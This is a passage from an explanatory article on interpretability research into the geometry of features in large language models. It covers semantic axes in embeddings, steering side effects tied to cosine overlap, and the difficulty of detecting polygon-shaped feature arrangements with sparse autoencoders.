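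Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, in the embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models (the vectors that represent tokens before any processing). For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and averaged the differences to get an axis. The positions of 301 words along these axes had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans.

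The 28 axes were far from independent. Three principal components captured 40 to 55% of the variation in the words' positions along them. Psychologists have found the same kind of compression in human ratings since the 1950s, with components for good versus bad, strong versus weak, and active versus passive.

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied the axes for 32 rating scales in the middle layers of two Llama models. When people's ratings on two scales were correlated, their axes tended to have a high cosine. Three principal components explained more than 45% of the variance among the axes in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model. If all the axes were orthogonal, three components would explain about 9%.

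These angles also affected the models' behaviour. When the researchers steered a word's representation along one axis, the model's rating of the word on other scales changed too. This side effect was larger when the two axes had a higher cosine. For example, moving a word towards "beautiful" can also make the model more likely to call it soft. Side effects were much smaller in the larger model, but the intended effect was also smaller, so the larger model doesn't necessarily keep the scales further apart.

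The researchers built these axes from words that people chose, and the model may not use the axes as basic features. For example, "kind" and "beautiful" both imply something good. If the model represents each as the sum of a shared "good" feature and a feature specific to that word, the two axes will overlap even if all three features are orthogonal. The studies therefore show meaningful overlap between concepts that people name, but not which features the model combines to represent them.

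Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues more broadly that listing a layer's features and when each is active doesn't fully explain the layer, because the arrangement of the feature directions also matters. A second network built from that list, with any nearly orthogonal set of directions, would lack relationships that the first one uses, such as the order of the days of the week. The paper also points out that two-dimensional maps of SAE features contain rich structure, though they should look like random noise if the features' positions were arbitrary.

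Later work, described in an earlier section, explains the order of the months by which words occur together, so a theory of superposition that includes correlations can account for it. The map of US cities is a better example for Apollo Research's argument, because that network learned it without any correlations between cities. The post leaves open whether such cases need separate explanations, an addition to the theory of superposition, or a replacement for it.

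### Which concepts is it safe to separate?

Removing an overlap can also remove information it carries. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this with whitening, which rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction. Others had used it to reduce the side effects of steering. Whitening the Gemma embeddings lowered the average correlation between word positions and human ratings by about 20%. This shows some distortion of the concepts, but the study didn't test whether a model would predict text less well with whitened embeddings.

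The toy models also suggest that making related features orthogonal would remove useful information. A network that has learned to treat "December" as evidence for "Christmas" would lose that evidence if the two directions became orthogonal. Separating "Christmas" from an unrelated word that rarely appears with it shouldn't distort either feature, though it would take up space that other features could use.

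A method could therefore penalise overlaps only between features that are not often active together. Neither SONI's noise nor the dictionary penalties in the previous section make this distinction, since both depend on the angles between features regardless of what the features mean.

Researchers who want to reduce overlap can reasonably reply that informative overlap can still cause unwanted side effects. Someone who suppresses a harmful concept usually wants to keep related harmless concepts. These are likely to be affected most, because side effects grow with the cosine between features, so a method that separates only unrelated features would leave the largest side effects in place. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, also notes that some reasoning depends on unusual combinations, such as "Christmas in July", that lack the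 familiar context.

One compromise is to change the intervention and leave the network as it is. Suppose the target direction v and a related direction u both have length 1 and a cosine of c. Adding a multiple of

v − c u

to the hidden vector doesn't change the reading along u, because its dot product with u is c − c = 0. The reading along v still changes, but by only 1 − c² times as much as it would if we added v itself. With a cosine of 0.5, the intervention keeps 75% of its strength. With a cosine of 0.9, it keeps only 19%, so this works poorly for concepts that are nearly the same. It also requires knowing in advance which directions to protect.

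Even a dot product of zero doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour will stay the same, because later layers process the hidden vector in non-linear ways. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied, and two vectors that each steer towards their own task but towards an unrelated one when added together. These examples show that researchers need to test an intervention's effects on behaviour as well as measure its angles, although they don't show how common the problem is, because Hewitt selected the vectors to behave this way.

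### Why nobody has seen the polygons

We need five accurate feature directions to identify a pentagon. In a toy model we can read them from the weight matrix W, but in a language model we have to estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

If an SAE misses some features, the ones it finds can look more independent than they are. In a regular pentagon, for example, each feature has a dimensionality of 0.4. If an SAE finds only two neighbouring corners, the formula gives each a dimensionality of 0.91, close to the value of 1 for an independent feature. Vompa argues that standard SAEs can find only features that a roughly linear readout can recover, so they may miss features that a model packs more densely.

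Errors in the estimated directions also distort the measured angles. If each estimated direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the true one and the errors are unrelated, every measured cosine shrinks to about 81% of its true value. The pentagon's two cosines, 0.31 and −0.81, would appear as 0.25 and −0.66, which don't match any regular polygon. SAEs can also merge two features or split one into several, which changes the angles less predictably.

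The polygons may also be rare or absent in large networks. They formed in models that read each feature through its own ReLU, so negative overlaps added little to the loss, but the residual stream is read in more complex ways. Correlations between features distort the shapes, and when many features are active at once, the overlaps can look like random noise. Unequal frequencies are perhaps less of an obstacle. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i, the features ranked 1,000 and 1,005 differ in frequency by only 0.5%, so a rare feature has many possible partners that are about equally rare.

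If polygons of unrelated features exist, their large negative cosines should make them easy to recognise. In Gemma 2 2B, the cosine between two corners of a triangle would be about 24 times as large in magnitude as is typical for two random directions. Researchers could search for such cosines among directions that recur across several separately trained SAEs, then compare those directions with ones derived from labelled texts.

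The next step would be to check whether each group lies in a plane, which a two-dimensional map isn't enough to show. The Gram matrix of a perfect pentagon has two eigenvalues of 2.5 and three of 0. With the estimation errors above, these would become about 2.2 and 0.19, while five unrelated directions would have eigenvalues close to 1.

Features that lie in a plane could also represent related concepts arranged in a ring, like the months. To match the polygons in toy models, the features should be unrelated in meaning and rarely active together. Researchers could then strengthen one feature and check whether the readings of the others change as expected from the angles between them, and whether later layers suppress the false signals.

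Researchers would also need to test the whole procedure on networks known to contain polygons. Otherwise, if they found none in a language model, they couldn't tell whether the polygons were absent or the procedure had missed them.
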